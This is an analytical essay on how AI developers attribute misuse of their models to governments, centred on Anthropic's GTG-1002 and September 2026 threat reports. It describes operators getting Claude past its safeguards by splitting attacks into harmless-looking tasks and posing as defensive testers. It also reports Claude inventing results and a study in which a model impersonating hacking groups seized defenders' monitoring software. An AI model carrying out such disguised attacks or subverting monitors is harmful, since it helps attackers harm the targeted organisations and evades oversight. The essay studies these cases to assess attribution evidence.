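Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish reports on the misuse of AI models. Meta has long reported on covert networks on Facebook and Instagram, but it can't see how people use its open-weight Llama models. xAI, the French developer Mistral, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear to publish a comparable series.

The published cases are therefore better evidence about American models that run on their developers' servers than about AI misuse in general. The public knows about APT28's use of Qwen because investigators found the malware, and Alibaba may never have noticed that use. A developer that reports misuse also looks worse than one that publishes nothing, which penalizes openness.

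The accused governments have said little. After the February 2024 reports, a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposed "groundless smears and accusations". Russian, Iranian and North Korean officials did not immediately respond. Neither Huo nor Antoniuk quotes a reply from Moscow or Tehran to the October 2026 report. OpenAI has so far faced nothing like the demands for proof that the FBI faced after blaming North Korea for the Sony attack. That could be because OpenAI's reports are more convincing, but governments also have less to fear from a company, and so less reason to answer it.

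## Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report and the standard of evidence

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers, whom it labelled GTG-1002, of using its AI model, Claude, to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's report, states that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, and VentureBeat reported four. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

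Anthropic believed this was the first documented large cyberattack to run mostly without people, and it spent almost the whole report on how the attack worked. It called the group state-sponsored without giving reasons. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic wrote that it had made this assessment "with high confidence", again without explaining why. Its staff later gave some reasons in an interview and in testimony to Congress.

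### How the operation worked

The operators built a framework around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. After a person entered a target, the framework split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually and assigned them to several copies of Claude. Claude could use a web browser and open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests.

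Anthropic described two parts of the operation in detail. In one, Claude scanned a target's systems, found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and reported back. After an operator approved the attack, Claude broke in and began exploring the internal network. Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude used stolen credentials to enter a database, copied account details, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the data by intelligence value. That took Claude two to six hours, and an operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and choosing what to steal.

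Claude also made things up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

### The grounds Anthropic gave later

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained the attribution in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets fitted the goals of the Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

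Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, testified to two congressional subcommittees on 17 December. In his written statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he first cited technical evidence from the hidden network the operators used to reach Claude. He also cited their targets, holidays and working hours, including their lunch breaks. Neither man named the earlier groups, the targets or the holiday.

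### Standards to judge it by

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into tactical questions about how the intruders got in, operational questions about how the attack was organised and what sort of attacker could have run it, and strategic questions about who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually increases from the tactical questions to the strategic ones, as it does in Lin's scheme.

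Rid and Buchanan also stress what intelligence officers call aperture, the range of sources that investigators can use. When American investigators traced a series of break-ins in the late 1990s to the Russian government, they combined network data with intercepted communications, human sources, and overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. An AI developer has far fewer kinds of sources to draw on.

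*Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, sets rules for how American intelligence agencies express uncertainty. It comes from ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies. Analysts who give a likelihood must use a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. Confidence is a separate measure of how good the basis for a judgement is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. An analyst may also think an accusation very likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one informant. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

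By this standard, Anthropic's "high confidence" is not an estimate of how probable state sponsorship was. The English version of *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, an article on the German technology news site heise, changed the phrase to "highly likely". "High confidence" is also vague as a measure of evidence. According to NIU, the American intelligence agencies' university, the 2007 version of ICD 203 required confidence levels without defining them, and agencies used them inconsistently.

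ICD 203 does not bind companies, but they could follow most of it without much difficulty. It requires analysts to describe their sources, separate what they know from what they assume, assess plausible alternatives and identify what would change their judgement. Anthropic did none of this for its attribution in the November report.

Anthropic's accusation also combines three claims that need different evidence: that a particular group, apparently in China, used the accounts; that the Chinese state was behind the group; and that Claude did most of the work.

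### Who did it

Anthropic is best placed to know what happened on its own service, because it could read the operators' instructions and see many accounts working on parts of the same attacks. Its claim that one organised group was using those accounts is credible, although outsiders cannot check it. When Mandiant accused the Chinese army of hacking in 2013, it published the number of logins and internet addresses it had seen, whereas Anthropic did not even say how many accounts it had banned.

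The public evidence that the operators were in China is weaker. China shares its single time zone with Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan and Western Australia. A pause for a Chinese holiday could rule out some of these places, but Anthropic did not name the holiday. China's official calendar for 2025 had no public holiday between early June and 1 October. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and then spent ten days banning accounts. The pause may have fallen on 3 September, when Beijing held a parade for the eightieth anniversary of victory over Japan, but that was not a national day off. Or the operators may have been using Claude for months before the attacks and paused for an earlier holiday. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the date of the pause.

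Rid and Buchanan point out that work schedules, which investigators often use to support a case, are easy to fake. An impostor would only have had to start work at nine in the morning, Beijing time. But the operators also hid where they were connecting from, and someone trying to frame China would probably have left more obvious clues.

Investigators have a stronger case when they can connect an account to a person. Rid and Buchanan give the example of a 2014 CrowdStrike report, in which a researcher traced the nickname "cpyy" through registration data to a man called Chen Ping. Photos in Chen's online album led the researcher to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Anthropic published no names, nicknames or places. The public evidence for an organised group is fairly good, the evidence that it was in China is moderate, and there is none about who its members were.

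### Who ordered it

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clue supports one explanation over the alternatives. If hackers sponsored by the Chinese state are five times as likely as other hackers to choose certain targets, then seeing those targets multiplies the odds of state sponsorship by five. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the Chinese state sponsored GTG-1002 and gives Klein's clues the illustrative ratios below.

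| Clue | If the clues are independent | If some overlap | If the analyst already knows the operators are in China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office hours | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Holiday pause | 1.5 | Counted with office hours | 1 |
| Targets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Odds of state sponsorship | 150 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Probability | 99.3% | 95.2% | 90.9% |

The first column multiplies all four ratios: 2 × 1.5 × 5 × 10 = 150. This is correct only if the clues are independent, and the hours and the holiday are not independent. People with jobs in China keep Chinese office hours and take Chinese holidays, so the holiday should not be very surprising to someone who has already noticed the hours. The second column therefore counts them as one clue.

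It also cuts the ratio for infrastructure from 10 to 2, because different hackers may share a supplier. Rid and Buchanan cite research by FireEye on "digital quartermasters", which provide the same software to several hacking groups. If a supplier also rents out hidden networks, two groups on the same network may have different employers. Graham testified that the attackers controlled their network. If he meant that nobody else used it, the overlap would be stronger evidence. The overlap is also no more reliable than the earlier attributions it depends on.

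The chance of being wrong is now 1 in 21 instead of 1 in 151. But the second column still gives office hours too much weight, because they help locate the operators but do little to identify their sponsor. An employee of the Ministry of State Security, a contractor and a private company that steals on its own initiative may all work from nine to six and take the same holidays. The third column again starts from even odds, but for an analyst who already knows the operators are in China, so the hours and the holiday add nothing.

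Analysts should also consider evidence against their conclusion. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers would more naturally build something in-house than use Claude, where Anthropic was likely to catch them. She concluded that they "did want to be seen" and were sending Washington a message. Her conclusion is hard to reconcile with the hackers' hidden network, many accounts and division of the attack into innocent-looking tasks. Graham thought they had probably chosen Claude because it was good at coding and working as an agent.

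Saade's observation is better evidence that the group was independent of the state. A contractor or criminal gang without a good model of its own might be more willing than a ministry to risk using Claude. If a state-sponsored group in China is half as likely as an independent one to take that risk, the odds of state sponsorship fall from 10:1 to 5:1, a probability of 83 percent, which is "very likely" on the ICD 203 scale.

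The rest of the estimate depends mostly on the targets, which Anthropic did not name. China's security ministry would be interested in technology companies and government agencies, but so would other spies, and banks also attract criminals. If the likelihood ratio for the targets is 2 instead of 5, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67 percent, which is only "likely". A list of the targets' industries and countries might have let readers judge this evidence without identifying any victim.

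The scale of the attack is also weak evidence of who was behind it. Anthropic called the group well-resourced and compared its reach to that of a state operation, but it also warned that AI could now let less experienced and poorly resourced groups carry out attacks of this size. The more of the work Claude did, the less the size of the attack reveals about who sponsored it. The operators mostly used open-source tools, which left little custom malware to compare with that of known groups.

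Anthropic reported two signs that the campaign was spying rather than theft for money. Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, and the operators seem to have handed access to other teams for longer operations. Criminals also sell access to networks they have broken into, but the sorting is harder to explain as crime for profit.

The operators could have been ministry officers or contractors working on the ministry's orders, and "state-sponsored" covers both. They could also have been a company that steals first and looks for a government buyer later, in which case the term may be wrong. Klein's clues would look much the same in all of these cases. Orders, contracts or payments would distinguish them, and developers sometimes see such evidence, as OpenAI did when operators had ChatGPT polish their reports to a superior. Klein's undisclosed evidence may be of this kind, but Anthropic's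 public evidence is weak on who ordered the operation.

Anthropic could have worded its judgement more carefully without revealing any secrets. It could have written that the operators very likely worked in China and that a Chinese state body likely sponsored them. In a separate sentence, it could have said that it had moderate confidence in the second judgement and that the main alternative was a freelance contractor. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described its attribution of another group as "consistent with public reporting". Readers can compare that attribution with the public reports, although AI is also making known groups easier to imitate.

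### How much Claude contributed

Anthropic has the records to determine how much of the attack Claude carried out on its own, and it gave more evidence on this than on China's role. At its peak, the group sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. Claude also took in much more data than it produced as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files instead of writing explanations for people to read. Anthropic's short post originally gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, and the company corrected the error the next day.

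The speed of the requests proves that they were automated, but not that Claude was making the decisions. The operators' own framework tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it.

The figure of 80 to 90 percent depends on what counts as work, which Anthropic did not define. In its two detailed examples, people accounted for between about 1 and 14 percent of the working time. If building the framework counts too, Claude's share could be much lower. For example, if each target took 100 hours, 85 of them Claude's, and people needed 1,000 hours to build the framework, Claude would have done 85 of 1,100 hours (8 percent) with one target and 2,550 of 4,000 hours (64 percent) with 30 targets. Counting decisions instead of hours would change the human share again, since people made perhaps four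 to six critical decisions in each attack.

The office hours also suggest that Claude needed people nearby. A framework that could run by itself could have worked through nights and weekends, but Klein's logs show that the group rarely worked then. An operator could at least have started a six-hour run before going home. The operators may have kept normal hours to look like ordinary customers, but Claude's need for people is a simpler explanation. Klein said that after listing a target's systems, Claude did not go on to the next step until a person had reviewed the list.

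Outside experts mostly accepted that Claude had taken part but doubted the percentage of the work Anthropic attributed to it. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation a hybrid and thought existing software could have achieved similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, found the attacks themselves trivial but thought it was new that an AI had largely coordinated them. In The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute saw a shift towards automation in which people still controlled key parts.

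According to heise, the security researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's report a "marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why the model would give attackers 90 percent of what they wanted when it so often obstructed or misled everyone else.

Experiments at the time suggest that such an operation was feasible. Researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. At the December hearing, the investor and former security chief Michael Coates cited a Stanford test on a live network, in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers. Since then, Google has reported that hackers run teams of AI agents. These findings make Anthropic's general account easier to believe, but they don't confirm the figure for September 2025.

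The public evidence that Claude carried out most of the individual steps is therefore good, but the percentage is little more than an estimate. It is also unclear how much the hackers gained from using Claude. Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people, and Graham called that a preliminary estimate. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had actually sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as well.

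### Whether to publish the indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. He added that the group used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect, so the report gave them nothing to act on. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, wrote that without indicators, organisations could not check whether the same hackers had attacked them too. He pointed to a recent advisory in which CISA and agencies from other countries had published detailed indicators of Chinese state espionage.

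Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. Graham said the recipients included other leading AI developers.

Private sharing works well for other AI companies, which could look for GTG-1002 if it moved to their models. Anthropic also notified the organisations it knew the group had affected. The group may also have attacked others without Claude, or with a competitor's model. Anthropic had no way of knowing who they were, and few of them would have had an agreement with it, but a public list could have reached them.

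Publishing old network addresses would probably have had little downside for Anthropic. It had banned the accounts about two months earlier, which gave the operators time to abandon that infrastructure. Organisations could still have searched their September logs for the addresses. Anthropic might have needed to leave out addresses that belonged to innocent people or that the authorities were still watching.

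Besides indicators, Easterly wanted prompts, code samples and an account of what had gone wrong. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the exact prompts that persuaded Claude to help, since they could be useful to other hackers. But it could have published how often Claude invented results and how often the operators stepped in. Those rates would have helped readers judge the 80 to 90 percent figure and revealed nothing about how Anthropic detects misuse.

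Public indicators would also have let outsiders test the accusation against China. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution improves after publication because other analysts add to the case, as several companies did with Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Security firms could have compared the attackers' addresses with the networks they already associate with Chinese hackers. The private recipients could make the same comparison, but Anthropic's report does not cite any of them as agreeing with the attribution.

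Anthropic could also have published such details without an accusation, as the Swiss did with Turla. In 2013 Kaspersky exposed two spying operations, MiniDuke and Icefog, without naming a suspected country. Rid and Buchanan write that the intruders still retreated in both cases.

### What Washington and Beijing made of it

The accusation grew as others repeated it. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said the group targeted about 30 and got into a few. At the December hearing, Coates placed the targets "across the United States", although Anthropic had described targets in several countries. Representative Seth Magaziner said the Chinese government had launched an AI-powered cyberattack against America, and used this to argue against selling advanced Nvidia chips to China.

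Anthropic's wording changed too. In November it called the group "Chinese state-sponsored". In December, Graham's written statement called the group "CCP-sponsored", referring to the Chinese Communist Party, and elsewhere only "affiliated" with the party. Sponsorship is a stronger claim than affiliation, and Graham cited no evidence specific to the party.

Beijing responded the day after the report, when a Bloomberg reporter raised it at a press briefing. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said he was not familiar with the specifics, rejected "groundless accusations" made without evidence, and said that China opposes hacking (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). He was right that Anthropic had published no evidence of who was responsible, though his denial doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. Anthropic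 could have made his answer harder to give by including in its report the reasons Klein gave CyberScoop.

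## Anthropic's September 2026 report and the weakening of behavioural clues

Ten months after it accused GTG-1002, Anthropic published a much longer threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which explains many of its attributions. The report describes hacking, propaganda, surveillance and other misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In some cases Anthropic identified a particular government office, and in others it would not even name the country. It also argued that investigators can no longer recognise a state by the skill of its hackers, a clue that attribution has long relied on.

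### A Russian and a Chinese hacking case

Under the heading "Russian espionage", Anthropic describes a group it labelled GTG-20006. The group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to send malware to hotel guests.

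Anthropic wrote that its attribution was "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for APT29, which the American and British governments say is part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator, who used the handle "JackPoterz", spoke Russian and had methods and targets that Anthropic called consistent with Russian state espionage. "Consistent with" means only that the evidence doesn't contradict the conclusion, and Anthropic's heading omits this qualification.

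The public reporting is less settled than Anthropic's wording suggests. ReliaQuest, a security firm, described part of the hotel campaign in July 2026 and found that its methods resembled those of APT28, which belongs to the GRU. According to SecurityBrief UK, the firm declined to attribute the campaign because it had found no shared infrastructure or other hard technical links. Eight days later Microsoft (2026) also noted the resemblance to APT28, but attributed the campaign to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, which is linked to a different Russian agency. Microsoft based this on similarities in phishing methods, email extraction and targets.

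Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with its investigation. About six weeks later, Anthropic cited public reporting whose conclusions may have rested partly on Anthropic's own evidence. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic said what Anthropic had contributed, so readers can't treat the two attributions as independent.

Anthropic was more reserved about GTG-10007, which it called a "sustained espionage operation" by Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, Hunan. Two were computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group had AI agents search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, including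 government agencies abroad.

Anthropic did not name a government as the sponsor or explain why not, and the evidence it gave is mixed. Thirteen agents collected military doctrine, regional defence reporting and policy papers on a schedule, and these topics matched the priorities of a state intelligence service. Anthropic also reported that the group retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, presumably through its automated workflows. But the intrusions that people carried out by hand hit only victims in China, where a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to steal a retailer's data. Students trying to impress an employer or a contractor training recruits might behave like this. The case could fall anywhere from step 3 of Healey's spectrum, where a state ignores the hackers, to step 7, where it gives them orders.

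Anthropic named no sponsor for these operators, although it seems to have known more about them than about anyone in GTG-1002, where it published no personal details. Naming no sponsor was reasonable, because knowing where someone studies does not establish who gives them orders.

### How firmly Anthropic blamed governments for propaganda and surveillance

The propaganda and surveillance cases show a wider range of certainty.

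| Case | Who was responsible, according to Anthropic | How firmly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-84002: campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and critics at the UN | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | High confidence |
| GTG-34007: tools for spying on Iranians | Units associated with Iran's paramilitary domestic security bodies | High confidence |
| GTG-34001: propaganda planning | People working in or for three named Iranian institutions | Stated as a finding, under the label "state-aligned" |
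| GTG-14022: briefings on Chinese dissidents | A contractor for Chinese government clients | Medium confidence |
| GTG-14010: recruiting informants on Uyghurs in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low confidence |
| GTG-30005: tracking American warships | An "Iran-nexus" actor | No level given |
| GTG-54004: fake grassroots posts in Kenya | An unknown organisation | "Plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition |
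| GTG-54002: about 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Traced to the company; no evidence that a government directed it |

In the Syrian case, Anthropic had low confidence about whether the operator was a contractor or a state security body acting directly. It did not express the same doubt about whether the operation served the Chinese government, a distinction readers could easily miss. For GTG-14022, it had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor and medium confidence that this actor was a contractor. Giving each claim its own level is much clearer than the single "high confidence" it gave in November 2025, although Anthropic still did not define the levels.

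The Iranian cases differ most in their evidence. The people behind GTG-34001 hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers because Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but they told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Their documents carried the branding of the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a state body, and public sources confirmed several of their roles. "State-aligned" is too weak a label for people who apparently worked inside state institutions.

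In GTG-34007, two units used 16 accounts to build surveillance tools and fed what they collected into the same case-management system. One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Anthropic found evidence that the units were responding to requests from senior officials. It did not publish this kind of evidence about orders for GTG-1002.

Anthropic's label for GTG-30005, "Iran-nexus", is much vaguer. GTG-30005 compiled handbooks on American naval forces, with a list of personnel taken from photo captions. The same account designed software for Iranian state systems, so a government connection is likely, but "nexus" could describe an officer, a contractor or a sympathiser. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026), published by Axios, refers to "an Iran-linked operation", which is equally vague. Anthropic named no sponsor for GTG-30006, who built malware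 and phishing pages for use against people in Iran. Some of the pages were disguised as tools for getting around censorship. People who want such tools are an obvious target for a security service, but criminals could use the same bait.

The states in the report are also less predictable than in most threat reports. They include the UAE, a close American partner. The operator in that case ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. A file of standing instructions named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic also exposed a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. These cases make it easier to believe that Anthropic applies its rules to everyone, though it named no Western government as a sponsor.

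In five cases of biological research, Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries involved. It also withheld some details of the research, though it did name chikungunya and bird flu. It explained that the researchers were working scientists, that it was not claiming they intended harm, and that identifying them could put them at risk of harm. It still described what they had tried to do and how they had evaded its controls, so the reports remain useful to other AI companies.

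### What outsiders can check

Unlike the November 2025 report, this one includes indicators of compromise for GTG-20006 and several criminal groups. Anthropic also listed the names of GTG-20006's malware. One of them, "CloudSyncSvc", closely resembles "Cloud Sync Service", the name under which a program in Microsoft's report installs itself, so outsiders can see that the two companies were probably looking at the same tool. Microsoft had already published four domains, six internet addresses and two file fingerprints from the hotel campaign, along with ready-made searches administrators could run.

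Anthropic published no such list for GTG-10007, although one could have helped the roughly fifty organisations that the group targeted. For GTG-20006, Anthropic gave no confidence level and no number of accounts. It did not explain how it had connected the accounts to Midnight Blizzard, or whether it had considered APT28, as ReliaQuest had.

Anthropic also softened its description of GTG-1002's operation to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", without giving a reason. This may just be loose drafting, but the weaker wording fits the public evidence better. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, describes GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus" actor.

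News coverage again went further than the report. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described the Russian campaign as having "hit" more than 20 government and defence organisations, but Anthropic's figure included some that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance.

### Why skill says less about who is responsible

Investigators used to reason that only a state could pay for enough skilled people to build custom tools and attack dozens of organisations at once. Anthropic thinks that, because of AI, sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

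Its best example is GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist who attacked political parties, media and think tanks in Europe. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14, partly by using a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. In another case, criminals linked to a collective called ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

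Likelihood ratios show the effect on attribution. Suppose that 40% of state groups but only 2% of other hackers could run a campaign on this scale. Seeing one would then multiply the odds of state sponsorship by 20. If AI allows 20% of the other hackers to do the same, the odds only double. The scale of a campaign would still be evidence of state sponsorship, but it would no longer be strong enough to support an accusation by itself.

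Anthropic's examples show that lone operators can now do this, but not how many do, because the company chose its most notable cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, covers a larger set of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scores each one for risk. The operators' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation in it. The median account used 16 attack techniques, a range that might have suggested a well-funded team five years earlier.

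The study supports Anthropic's claim only indirectly, because the score measures how dangerous an account was, and the researchers did not compare state hackers with others. Claude also graded the operators' skill from their prompts and use of tools, so a user who lets the model do the difficult parts may look less skilled than he is.

AI is weakening another traditional clue, the reuse of code. Investigators often connect attacks by finding the same code in each, as the FBI did with the Sony hack, but that becomes harder if the code keeps changing. GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did.

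Anthropic argues that intent now distinguishes states from other attackers better than skill does. An attacker's choice of victims often shows its intent. GTG-20006 spent several days taking apart the vision system of a military drone, which is hard to explain as ordinary crime. But GTG-10007 collected what a state would want, and Anthropic could not say that it worked for one.

### When the account belongs to a victim

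A developer normally starts an attribution from the account that was used, so it has a serious problem if that account belongs to someone other than the attacker. Companies that build Claude into their own software use an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies them and charges their account. Anyone who steals the key can use Claude in their name. According to Anthropic, thieves can sell the key, make its owner pay for their attacks, and make those attacks appear to come from the owner.

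GTG-50029 ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that its requests blended in with real customers' requests. In the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In all the cases Anthropic described, the thieves took the keys from its customers, not from Anthropic.

Stolen keys are most likely to lead a developer to blame the wrong party when the owner is a plausible suspect. Suppose hackers steal a Turkish defence company's key and use it against Greek ministries. The account's name, billing details and history would all point to Turkey. The developer could compare the attacks with the company's usual requests. It could also ask the company whether it recognised them, but that would alert the company if it were guilty. Anthropic's published examples of stolen keys involve criminals and an activist,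 but a state could buy keys on the same black market.

Even without theft, an account doesn't always correspond to one person. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In one of the biological cases, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared a reseller's access. Anthropic also alleges that two Chinese AI companies secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, so some people used it without knowing. One of these customers was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry and thought the answers came from DeepSeek. An analyst who saw only the prompts might have reported that the Russian military was using Claude.

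### One model imitating five hacking groups

If AI can do the work of skilled hackers, it may also be able to copy the habits of particular groups. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested this in June 2026 with one model, Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the public profiles of five state groups in turn: APT28 and APT29, the Russian groups involved in the hotel case; APT44, the GRU's Unit 74455; APT41 from China; and Lazarus from North Korea. The model then attacked two simulated networks defended by other AI agents, in a total of 20 runs.

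All ten runs against a simulated company succeeded, compromising between 2 and 12 machines. All ten against a better-partitioned military network failed or ended in stalemate. In the successful runs, the researchers measured precision, the share of the model's techniques that also appear in MITRE's profile of the group it was imitating.

| Group imitated | Techniques observed | Found in the group's profile | Precision |
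| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that investigators could plausibly mistake the imitations for the real groups, and that false-flag attacks, in which hackers pose as somebody else, are now trivially easy for anyone with access to a suitable model. Their results do not support such a strong conclusion. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, the security company that built the attacking system and one of the two defending models, so the company was testing its own products. They also gave the model profiles from MITRE's public catalogue and then checked its behaviour against the same catalogue, so a high score mainly shows that the model followed its instructions.

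No analyst tried to identify the groups, and precision doesn't measure whether one could. Many hackers use the same common techniques, so a run imitating Lazarus might match APT28's profile nearly as well. To find out, the researchers would have needed to score each run against all five profiles and include runs with no profile. All 20 runs began with the same three techniques. In eight of the ten successful runs, the model also took over the defenders' monitoring software, which is not in any of the profiles. The paper's discussion section says the attacks were hard to tell apart because they were "too generic", which suggests that they didn't imitate particular groups convincingly.

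The imitations also lacked several things that analysts look for, including custom malware, targeted phishing emails and attempts to destroy evidence. All the main runs used one model and one set of supporting software, but a preliminary test with different supporting software gave similar precision for APT28 and APT29.

The experiment does show that techniques matching a group's public profile are weak evidence that the group was responsible, because anybody can now have a model work from that profile. Microsoft's attribution to Midnight Blizzard rested partly on similar methods, though also on the choice of victims. A developer has an advantage over other investigators if an impostor uses its hosted model, because it can find the instruction to imitate APT28 in its logs, which the victim can't see. It has no such advantage if the impostor uses an open-weight model.

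### Evidence that is harder to imitate

Account history is difficult to fake because much of it has nothing to do with an attack. GTG-10007's history included preparation for a job interview at a Chinese security company, which a convincing impostor would have had to imitate. In one of the Chinese surveillance cases, a user mentioned being an information security officer for the state. Operators reveal such details over months of routine work, usually without expecting anyone to read them. With a stolen key, however, most of the history belongs to the victim, and a careful impostor could plant a few false remarks.

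Payments can show who is behind an operation as well as who carried it out. Anthropic found that the operator in the Emirati case had also funded the network of fake accounts. But payment records can mislead if the payer used a false identity, and fraudulent resellers often pay with stolen cards. Anthropic cited no billing records for its attributions to governments.

Infrastructure is useful evidence because separate operations rarely share a private server by accident. LKM's fake news sites looked independent, but shared hosting allowed Anthropic to trace about 70 of them to one account. This evidence identified the company but not its customers. Such evidence may become scarcer, since GTG-20006 had AI agents register domains and set up its servers, which makes them easy to abandon.

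Human sources are the least vulnerable to imitation by AI. In the Central African Republic, Anthropic banned a Russian speaker who was producing propaganda for a local radio station. Its investigation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group of investigators who had independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic could then say that they worked for Politology and call the operation "Russian state-directed". A month later, OpenAI did not feel able to do the same in its own suspected Politology case.

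People can lie and forge documents too, so evidence is more reliable if it predates the activity being attributed. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform, apparently for S2T, which open sources suggest is an Israeli-Singaporean company. The platform closely matched a product in an S2T brochure that journalists had found among leaked Colombian military files and described in February 2023. Nobody could have forged that brochure to frame S2T for an account that Anthropic found three years later.

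## Palo Alto Networks' decision not to name China, and the motives of commercial disclosers

A company can have good evidence against a state and still not name it publicly. On 5 February 2026 Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity firm, exposed a spying campaign by a group it labelled TGR-STA-1030. The hackers had probed networks in nearly every country and broken into government and infrastructure organisations in 37. According to Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026), the victims included five national police and border agencies, three finance ministries, and the Czech parliament and army. Palo Alto attributed the campaign to "a state-aligned group that operates out of Asia".

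The following week, Reuters reported that a draft by the firm's researchers had connected the group to Beijing. Two people familiar with the matter said executives had ordered the wording changed. In January, Reuters had reported that China was banning software from about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto, on national security grounds. The executives reportedly feared that China would also retaliate against the firm's staff in China or its clients elsewhere.

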